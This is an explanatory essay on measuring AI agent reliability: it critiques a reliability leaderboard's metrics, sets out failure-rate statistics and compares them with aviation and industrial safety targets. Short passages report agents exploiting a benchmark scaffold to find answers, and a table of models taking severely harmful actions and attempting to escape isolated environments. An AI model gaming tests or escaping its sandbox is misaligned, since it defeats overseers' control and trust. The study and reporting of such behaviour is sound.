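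The metrics for action mix and action order compare the agent's steps across runs. Agents are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them. On the combined board, which gives the two benchmarks equal weight, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. An order that changes between runs makes an agent's work harder to audit, though it may not matter to a customer.

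An agent can also earn a high consistency score by failing consistently. On Princeton University's GAIA board, an agent with a success rate of only 12.9% has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as the top three agents. An agent with a success rate that low can't score below 0.55, whereas one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. This complicates the study's finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more often, which can by itself raise their scores.

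### Robustness

Each robustness metric compares the agent's success rate under changed conditions with its normal one:

robustness = success rate under the change / normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%. The ratio compares totals, so gains and losses on individual scenarios cancel out. An agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten scenarios it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail. Capping the score at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because an unlucky fall lowers the score but a lucky rise can't take it above 1.

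For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. This test separates the models better than any other robustness metric. The agent ranked first for reliability on GAIA normally answers 68.5% of questions correctly, but its wording score of 0.77 implies a success rate of about 53% on the reworded questions. Rewording has a weaker effect on the airline scenarios, perhaps because an agent with few tools has fewer ways to go wrong after misreading a request.

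Some of the rewordings may have changed the task as well as its style. One original question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A rewording mentions France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps. Other rewordings could lose a necessary detail. The filters in the published protocol remove only formatting debris and texts shorter than ten characters.

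Agents did well when the researchers changed data formats, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or showing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also seemed to tolerate technical faults in a fairly mild test, and eight of the 15 have a rounded fault score of 1.00 on the combined board. The harness made 20% of calls fail at first, most often with a timeout or a server error. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only 10.5% of the faults reach the agent.

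If the experiments ran the code as printed, about 2% of the agent's calls had a fault, and a run of ten calls had a 19% chance of including at least one. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle an unreliable system. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice and omit, for example, a new version of a company's software interface.

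### Predictability

After each run, the researchers showed the agent its own transcript and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Calibration compares these answers with the results. The runs go into ten groups by stated confidence. For each group b, which contains n_b of the N runs, the formula uses the average confidence c_b and the success rate s_b:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − c_b|

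Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Under the rules in Princeton University's *Methodology*, a tie counts as half, so an agent whose ratings carry no information scores 0.5. The Brier score uses the confidence c in each run, converted to a number from 0 to 1, and the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

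Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

(Statisticians usually call the average itself the Brier score, with lower values being better.) Four imaginary agents show how the metrics differ:

| Success rate | Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 90% on successes, 40% on failures | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
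| 50% | Always 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs ratings with good discrimination. The second agent's ratings match its average success rate exactly, but they can't help anyone find the failed runs. The third agent is less well calibrated, yet a clerk who checked every run rated below 50% would catch all its failures.

Real agents have improved mainly at calibration. Newer Claude models in particular give confidence ratings much closer to their success rates, although overconfidence is still common on the airline scenarios. Discrimination has improved somewhat on those scenarios but has stayed flat or declined on GAIA. The agent with the highest success rate on GAIA (79.2%) has the lowest discrimination on the leaderboard (0.57).

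The dashboard description on Princeton University's *Key Findings* page also lists abstention, which means declining a task the agent would probably fail. However, the published tables have no column for it, and the methodology doesn't define it. The closest measure is a risk-coverage score, which tracks how the error rate changes if the agent handles only the tasks it is most confident about. Princeton calculates this score but leaves it out of the overall result. On the airline scenarios, most models' confidence ratings were no better than random for choosing which runs to trust. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

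The researchers rely on an agent's own rating because companies that sell access to leading models usually don't reveal the models' internal probabilities. A company using an agent can also have a second model read the transcript and estimate the chance of success, as the paper mentions, though this adds delay and cost. The researchers therefore overstate their case when they call the agent's own rating the only method available to ordinary users.

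### Safety

Here safety means limited harm when something goes wrong, and the study doesn't test attacks or an agent's values. GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for violations of set rules. In the airline scenarios, for example, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund the right amount and not make exceptions because a customer pleads or threatens to complain. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. The harm score covers only the runs with at least one, and uses the worst violation in each:

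harm score = 1 − average severity of the worst violations

Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. These labels are more lenient than they look, because GPT-4o first rates severity from 0 to 10 and the researchers then convert the rating. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposing personal data as an example, but the conversion treats that range as medium. The dimension score combines frequency and severity:

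safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × their average severity)

Recent models break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations. Harm scores are noisy when violations are rare. On GAIA, several agents have a harm score of 0.50 and a compliance score that rounds to 1.00, so their harm scores depend on at most a handful of runs.

### The overall score

The dashboard ranks agents by an equal average of three dimensions:

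overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, with the two action metrics together making up one third. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore makes up one third of the overall score, and outcome consistency one ninth. Fault and environment robustness, on which most agents already score near the maximum, together have twice the weight of outcome consistency.

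Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare, severe harm. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They say safety should be a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for unsafe behavior.

Leaving safety out of the total is sensible, but the safety score is also an average. The agent in the paper's example would score 0.99 for safety, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. Combining the benchmarks also hides differences between them. Every agent has a compliance score of at least 0.98 on GAIA, but one agent's combined compliance is 0.67, so it broke a rule in roughly two-thirds of its airline runs.

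The overall score has the same weakness. Two agents on the combined board both succeed about 50% of the time:

| Metric | Seventh place | Ninth place |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Consistency dimension | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Predictability | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The agent in seventh place is much less consistent in whether it succeeds, but it scores slightly higher on overall consistency because its actions and costs vary less. Consistent costs to the airline don't help a customer who is granted a refund one day and refused it the next.

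The overall score isn't fully separate from success, either. Across the 15 agents, its correlation with the success rate is 0.92, and about three-quarters of that relationship comes from predictability. An agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its success rate, as in the first row of the table of imaginary agents. So when agents are overconfident, a higher success rate raises their predictability score even if their self-knowledge hasn't improved.

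An agent can also be reliable while failing most of its tasks. On GAIA, an agent that answers 25.7% of questions correctly has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one that answers 76.2%. This is expected when reliability is measured separately from success, and a specialist that fails in a stable, recognisable way can be useful. But the reliability score alone isn't enough to choose an agent. The researchers agree, and recommend that leaderboards publish reliability profiles alongside success rates and that users look at the metrics most relevant to their own work.

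### Has reliability lagged behind success?

The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline scenarios and very small on GAIA. The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four had noticeably higher success rates than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

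For the final version, the researchers also fixed the GAIA scaffold. Agents could previously open a file that contained the correct answer, recognise the benchmark from a folder's name, or find copies of the answers online. They had also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Differences between the preprint's GAIA scores and the current ones may therefore reflect these repairs as well as the models.

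The comparison between the two trends is weaker than it looks on a chart, because the scales don't have the same room for improvement. Twelve of the 15 agents already score at least 0.92 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score. Even a large improvement in outcome consistency would barely change the overall score. The separate metrics are better evidence for the researchers' argument. Agents are still sensitive to wording, and on GAIA they have become no better at recognising which of their answers are wrong.

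In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that although reliability has improved more slowly than success rates, its progress isn't necessarily slow. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the one before, but their data on 15 models can't show whether they are right.

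### Objections and replies

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can safely report 100% confidence, so some critics might say that capable enough agents will be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks. In their post, they estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before its unpredictability stopped mattering. The correlation of 0.92 suggests that the overall score adds less information to the success rate than they hoped. The individual metrics add more, as the two agents with success rates near 50% show.

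Consistency can also be undesirable. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that varies its approach may find a way around an obstacle. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or drop any metric that conflicts with their goals. This works for a company that runs its own evaluation, but the public ranking uses one set of weights for everybody.

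A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, criticises the lack of guidance on choosing those weights. In finance, for instance, a broken rule may cost far more than an unpredictable bill. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics overlap, so that the total counts the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues admit that their choices are partly subjective, but point out that they took the dimensions from established engineering practice and fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments. Fixing the list early guards well against picking metrics that support a conclusion, but it doesn't justify giving the Brier score three times the weight of outcome consistency.

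The researchers tested two benchmarks with one scaffold each, which is a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. They call their findings tentative and plan to add scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. The airline set is so small that one scenario changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. The results may also be too favourable where the researchers set the temperature to 0, because a company may need a higher setting to get the best success rate.

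The safety scores are also weaker because an AI judge, GPT-4o, produces them. The PREreview reviewer objects that the study doesn't establish how reliable the judge is. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people check the results. Until then, the safety scores deserve more caution than the consistency scores, which come from τ-bench's database checks and GAIA's answer key. Im tested other judges, and most of them passed runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. GPT-4o may make similar mistakes, although it had a list of specific rules to check.

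The incidents at the start of the paper don't validate the metrics either, because Rabanser and colleagues matched the metrics to failures they already knew about. They conclude that the metrics could have exposed each weakness before release, and suggest, for example, that a severity test would have flagged Replit's agent. A stronger test would score agents before release and then check whether those with low scores caused more trouble in use.

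### What engineers mean by reliability

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The overall score doesn't measure this probability. An agent that scores 0.87 doesn't necessarily work 87% of the time, and an airline can't use the score to calculate how many wrong cancellations to expect per thousand calls.

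Rabanser and colleagues say they haven't measured reliability in this sense. They argue that the traditional definition doesn't yet fit agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, the range of requests is open-ended, and the surrounding software keeps changing. They describe their metrics as a working measure and note that software engineers also counted defects long before they had formal models of reliability.

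The argument is strongest for general assistants, which may receive almost any request. An airline that uses an agent for bookings, by contrast, can define what counts as a wrong cancellation, count how often each kind of request arrives and control which tools the agent can use. It could therefore estimate the probability of failure directly, if it ran enough tests.

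## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

An airline can estimate how often an agent cancels the wrong ticket by running tests and counting the mistakes. But if the agent makes none in 50 runs, its failure rate could still be well above zero. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. For 50 runs without a failure, the bound is 5.8%, so an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 50.

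The bound has a simple approximation. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

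One failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a team that expects one failure should plan a longer test, of about 47,000 runs, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

Small tests can miss rare failures even when researchers cause them deliberately. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool failed at random at chosen rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 groups of 50 trials contained a failure. At those rates, about 88 of the groups would be expected to have no failures by chance alone.

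### Why five runs of 26 scenarios are not 130 tests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 26 airline scenarios five times each. No agent has passed all 130 runs, but if one did and the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%.

But repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so running the same 26 requests again adds little evidence about how the agent would handle a 27th. The test would contain only 26 independent observations if failures depended entirely on the request, for an upper bound of 10.9%, and 130 if failures had nothing to do with the request. Real agents fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, a standard correction reduces the 130 runs to the equivalent of 43 independent ones, for a bound of about 7%.

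In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that read official hazard warnings for chemicals, using nine substances and ten runs per substance. They put the effective size of the whole test between 9 and 267. The best agent made no mistakes in its 90 runs. The upper end of their estimated range for its failure rate was 3.6% when they treated each run as independent, and 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

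A company may also need a separate bound on the failure rate for each kind of situation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser sensors in cars, requires about 3/α independent failure-free units for each driving condition, where α is the highest acceptable error rate. Similarly, an airline that wants to show that refunds, changes and cancellations each have a failure rate below 1% needs 300 failure-free runs of each.

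Long tests need very accurate graders too. If a grader wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, a perfect agent will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 runs, and someone will have to review each case. A grader that misses half of all real failures is more dangerous, because n runs with no recorded failures then support an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate.

### From a failure rate to expected harm

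An agent that handles 100 cases a day and fails 1% of the time will fail about once a day. If it instead fails once in 10,000 cases, it will fail about once every 100 days, and showing that its failure rate is this low would take 300 days of real cases without a failure.

Whether one failure a day is acceptable depends on what the failures do. Expected harm combines frequency and severity by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and adding the results:

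expected harm per case = Σ (failure rate × cost of that failure)

The costs here are invented:

| Failure | Rate | Cost | Expected harm per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds too much | 1 in 100 | $20 | $20 |
| Cancels a family's flights | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Leaks the customer database | 1 in 10 million | $2 million | $20 |

The three failures have the same expected harm, but a company could absorb the first every day and might not survive the third. A company handling 100 cases a day would suffer the leak about once in 274 years. If 1,000 such companies used the same agent, one of them would suffer it about every 100 days.

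Averages measured in tests can also miss rare failures. The agent has a 97% chance of completing 300 test cases without cancelling any family's flights by mistake, so the measured harm from that failure will usually be zero. A cautious company would instead use the upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a wrong cancellation, it could rule out a rate above 1%, which still allows an expected loss of up to $2,000 a day.

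*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for qualifying agents that can include a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The result depends on the percentage chosen. Excessive refunds and wrong cancellations both have an average loss of $20 in the worst 1% of cases, but in the worst 0.01% the average is $2,000 for cancellations and still $20 for refunds.

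### The operational profile

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a claim about reliability therefore has to name the users and conditions it covers. One way to do this is to weight the test results by the operational profile, the mix of requests and conditions in real use. If w_c is the share of real cases in category c and s_c is the agent's success rate there:

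success rate in use = Σ w_c s_c

Agents A and B from the online shop show how this can affect a ranking. Suppose 80% of the shop's real cases are refunds, 10% are shopping and 10% are security.

| Agent | Shopping | Refunds | Security | Pooled leaderboard score | Success rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 30% | 77.7% | 44% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 60% | 69.2% | 69% |

Despite leading the leaderboard, A would fail more than half of this shop's customers.

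Reweighting makes the result more relevant but less precise. Refunds now have 80% of the weight, yet the benchmark has only 20 refund scenarios. A's standard error rises from 3.1 points to about 9, and B's lead of 25 points is only about two standard errors of the difference between them. The shop should write more refund scenarios before it relies on the new figures.

Real models can also be uneven like A. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored about 91% on one set of reading questions and 55% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were of the first kind, its success rate would be about 84%. With the opposite mix, it would be about 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both sets, so the mix would affect its success rate much less.

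Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often an agent will fail. Most benchmarks are closer to the first kind, because their developers choose difficult cases. The number of faults found can be a poor guide to reliability. In a study of nine IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent about one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

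The profile can be hard to estimate. A company's logs show what customers asked last year, but a storm can fill an airline's queue with cancellations in an hour. A profile that lists only "refund requests" would also miss variation in how people phrase them. Zhao cites an experiment in which an older model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

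### Targets in aviation, industrial control and driving

Some industries set numerical limits on failure and make them stricter as the consequences get worse. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for manufacturers, gives these limits for large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
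| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure, one per billion flight hours, applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately, although it is often quoted as the limit for all of them together. It dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together, assumed there were at most 100 kinds, and divided the limit equally among them.

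No manufacturer could demonstrate this figure by testing alone, because the rule of three would require three billion flight hours without the failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

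Aviation therefore relies heavily on design. The FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. If two parts fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use strict, documented checks of the requirements, design and software. The FAA warns that meeting the probability target isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

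The standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4 for industrial control. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range for SIL 4 as one dangerous failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures.

A SIL applies to one precisely defined safety function. An overview from the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A comparable claim about an airline agent might cover one safeguard, such as blocking refunds above the authorised amount, rather than everything the agent does.

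For automated driving, the obvious benchmark is human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The exact form of the rule of three gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

miles = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Less severe events require far less driving because they are more common. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

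| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for SIL 1: below 1 failure in 10 demands | About 30 demands |
| Lower limit for SIL 4: below 1 failure in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
| Human death rate in driving | 275 million miles |
| One kind of catastrophic aircraft failure | 3 billion flight hours |

Agent developers have started to use explicit targets too, though much lower ones. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on questions about hospital records. They looked for the rule that would send the fewest doubtful answers to a clinician while bringing the combined success rate to 76%, then checked it on new cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same success rate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach the target, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

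### Getting by with fewer ordinary tests

A team can look for a rare failure by writing requests that might cause it, instead of waiting for it to turn up in ordinary requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt to get into another customer's account, a random sample would need about 300,000 requests to include 300 such attempts, but a team can write 300 directly. If the agent resists them all, its failure rate on such attempts is below 1% with 95% confidence, so these attempts should cause fewer than one failure per 100,000 requests overall.

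That calculation requires a good estimate of how common the attempts are, and test attempts as varied and skilful as real ones. It also leaves out dangers the team didn't think of. Zhao notes that a team can combine targeted and ordinary cases in one estimate by testing the dangerous ones more often, then weighting the results to match how often each case occurs in real use, a method called importance sampling.

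Some tests are also more informative than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails against a model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer, when those prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 1,000. This comparison requires known success rates, and a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence of whether a model is safe.

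Simulation makes large numbers of tests affordable. Butler and Finelli's calculation is discouraging partly because a flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second, all of which count towards its hourly failure rate. An airline agent may handle only 100 cases a day, and a test harness can run many conversations at once. HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, so a large company could afford 30,000. Writing 30,000 different realistic scenarios is harder, and simulated customers must cause the same failures as real ones. More runs narrow the margin of error but don't correct for simulated customers who are too polite or too well informed. The company can check the simulation against real use for common failures, but it has to assume that the simulation is also accurate for rare ones.

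Prior evidence can also reduce the number of new tests needed. Suppose an earlier version of an agent completed 20,000 independent runs without a failure, and a company counts each as half a run. It would then need another 20,000 clean runs, instead of 30,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The discount is a judgment about how similar the versions are, and test results may not show whether it was right.

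Extrapolating from past improvement is riskier. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first bug fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend had continued exactly, the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach an aviation-style target, and finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

Engineers can also combine several components that are each easy to test, as aircraft designers do. This works only if the components fail independently, which is doubtful for agents built on similar models and given the same instructions. When Tunctürk and colleagues had three models vote on each chemical's hazard warnings, the vote protected against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than the best model alone. The software that counts the votes can fail too.

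Finally, a company can learn from real use. It might start by having a clerk approve every action, which would catch wrong cancellations before they happened. Monitoring uses the true operational profile, but it works only if people notice the failures, and a customer who receives too much money may never complain. If the agent acts without approval, the company must also be able to tolerate the failures it counts, so monitoring can't be the main evidence that the agent won't cause a disaster.

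### How updates weaken earlier evidence

A run of tests without failures is evidence only about the agent that was tested. Zhao counts the model, instructions, document search, filters and request routing as parts of the tested configuration, and changing any of them can alter the failure rate. An earlier estimate can also become outdated if customers ask different things or graders define failure differently.

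Agents can change faster than this evidence accumulates. At 100 cases a day, it takes 300 days to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, and a popular coding scaffold may go through more than 600 releases in that time. Testers who restarted the count after every release would never finish, but if they ignored the releases, they would be treating hundreds of slightly different agents as one.

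Other industries take changes seriously because they can cause incidents. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which changes made after the equipment entered service were the main cause of 20%. The FAA requires at least an assessment of how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies, or the manufacturer may need a new plan.

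A company using an agent can do something similar. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes attaching an invalidation list to each reliability claim, stating in advance which changes would make the claim invalid. The company can also keep the same model and scaffold versions for as long as possible and rerun a fixed set of scenarios after each update. If the new version passes 300 independent scenarios, the company can rule out a failure rate above 1%. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it still has to argue that most of the evidence from the old version applies to the new one.

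## The case for and against treating a ranking as evidence of readiness

Few companies will run 30,000 tests before they choose an agent. Many will start with a leaderboard because it is free and the tests have already been run. A ranking can be useful to them if it is better than the other evidence they could easily get, even if it doesn't prove that an agent is ready for a particular job.

### What buyers can find out without a leaderboard

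The main alternative to a ranking is the vendor's own material, which usually contains little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

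Developers may have done much more testing than they disclosed, but buyers can't judge an agent by tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Vendors also choose the examples they demonstrate and can rehearse them. A benchmark gives every agent the same scenarios and counts the failures, which is why Kapoor and colleagues built HAL.

This advantage shrinks if the vendor runs the benchmark itself and publishes only its best attempt. The score may also come from a different product than the one the buyer is considering. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer will often find a public score for the product's underlying model running in a different scaffold.

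### Ruling an agent out

A poor score can save a company the cost of a trial. If an agent fails most of the simple refund requests in a test, an airline has little reason to expect better results with real customers. But that conclusion holds only if the test was fair to the agent.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of 240 real freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the hired professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good. In *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper that introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%.

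Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspected that the original set-up had held the agents back. The agents had one hour for projects that had taken professionals 29 hours on average, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software. The index's developers then extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4%, which suggests that the low scores were mostly not caused by the set-up.

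They were also soon out of date. Thirteen months after the launch, the best reported score was 41.3%. A company that ruled out agents for this kind of work in 2025 would have needed to reconsider within a year.

### Whether results carry over from one test to another

Most jobs have no benchmark that matches them exactly, so a ranking is more useful if agents that do well on one test also do well on others. Tests of capability often show this pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* attributes about two-thirds of the variation in scores across agent benchmarks to one common factor. Brand and Burnham similarly expect progress on tests of paid work to go along with real usefulness.

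An agent's rank carries over from one test to another better than its score does. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations. It scored 2.5% on the RLI. In both tests, experts compared the agent's work with a professional's. But GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take about seven hours, while the RLI has longer projects with images, sound and video. A company deciding whether GPT-5.2 could do professional work would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which test it used.

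For safety, even the order of the ranking may not carry over. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from two simulated tests of reckless behaviour. One was a security exercise the model couldn't solve within the permitted limits, and the other was a set of coding jobs it couldn't finish without trying to leave its isolated environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, security exercise | Runs with an escape attempt, coding jobs |
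|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 did worse than five of the other models in the security exercise and better than all of them on the coding jobs. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, because an AI model set up the situations and the results depend on how it did so. A buyer who cares about recklessness should still look for a test that resembles the planned job rather than rely on a general safety ranking.

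### Using a minimum score as a gate

A company can set a minimum score that any agent must reach before it moves on to a trial, instead of choosing the top agent. Chatrath and colleagues qualify agents in a similar way, and Rabanser and colleagues would also treat safety this way. A minimum score is a better test of readiness than a rank, because even the top-ranked agent may not be good enough.

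However, a gate needs accurate scores, while a ranking can still be correct when errors affect every agent in the same direction. The RLI's developers learned this when they tried to replace their human judges with an AI judge. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they adjusted the AI judge until its overall rate for four earlier models matched the human one, then used it on two newer models.

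| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But if a company had set a gate at 15%, both new models would have passed with the AI judge and failed by a wide margin with human judges.

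One project shows how such errors can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it. To notice these problems, a judge has to inspect the file in 3D software, which AI judges are still poor at using. A company that sets a gate should therefore have people check a sample of the verdicts for each new model, even if the grader was accurate for the last one.

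### First place is not a pass

A ranking always puts some agent first, even when no agent is good enough. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks, the top agent passes 45.9% of 122 tasks. The next five pass between 41.0% and 43.4%, so first and sixth place are six tasks apart. An employer using the top agent for this kind of work would still have to redo more than half of it.

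On easier jobs, even a low-ranked agent may be good enough. If ten agents can all look up orders well enough, the ranking may separate them by differences that no customer would notice, and the shop should probably choose by price or speed. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same pass rate on Agents' Last Exam, but Kimi's total running time is 61 hours and Claude's is 177.

### Freelance projects as a test of real work

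The RLI is closer to paid work than most benchmarks because its projects had real clients. Its scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the November result.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 of 240 |
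| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |
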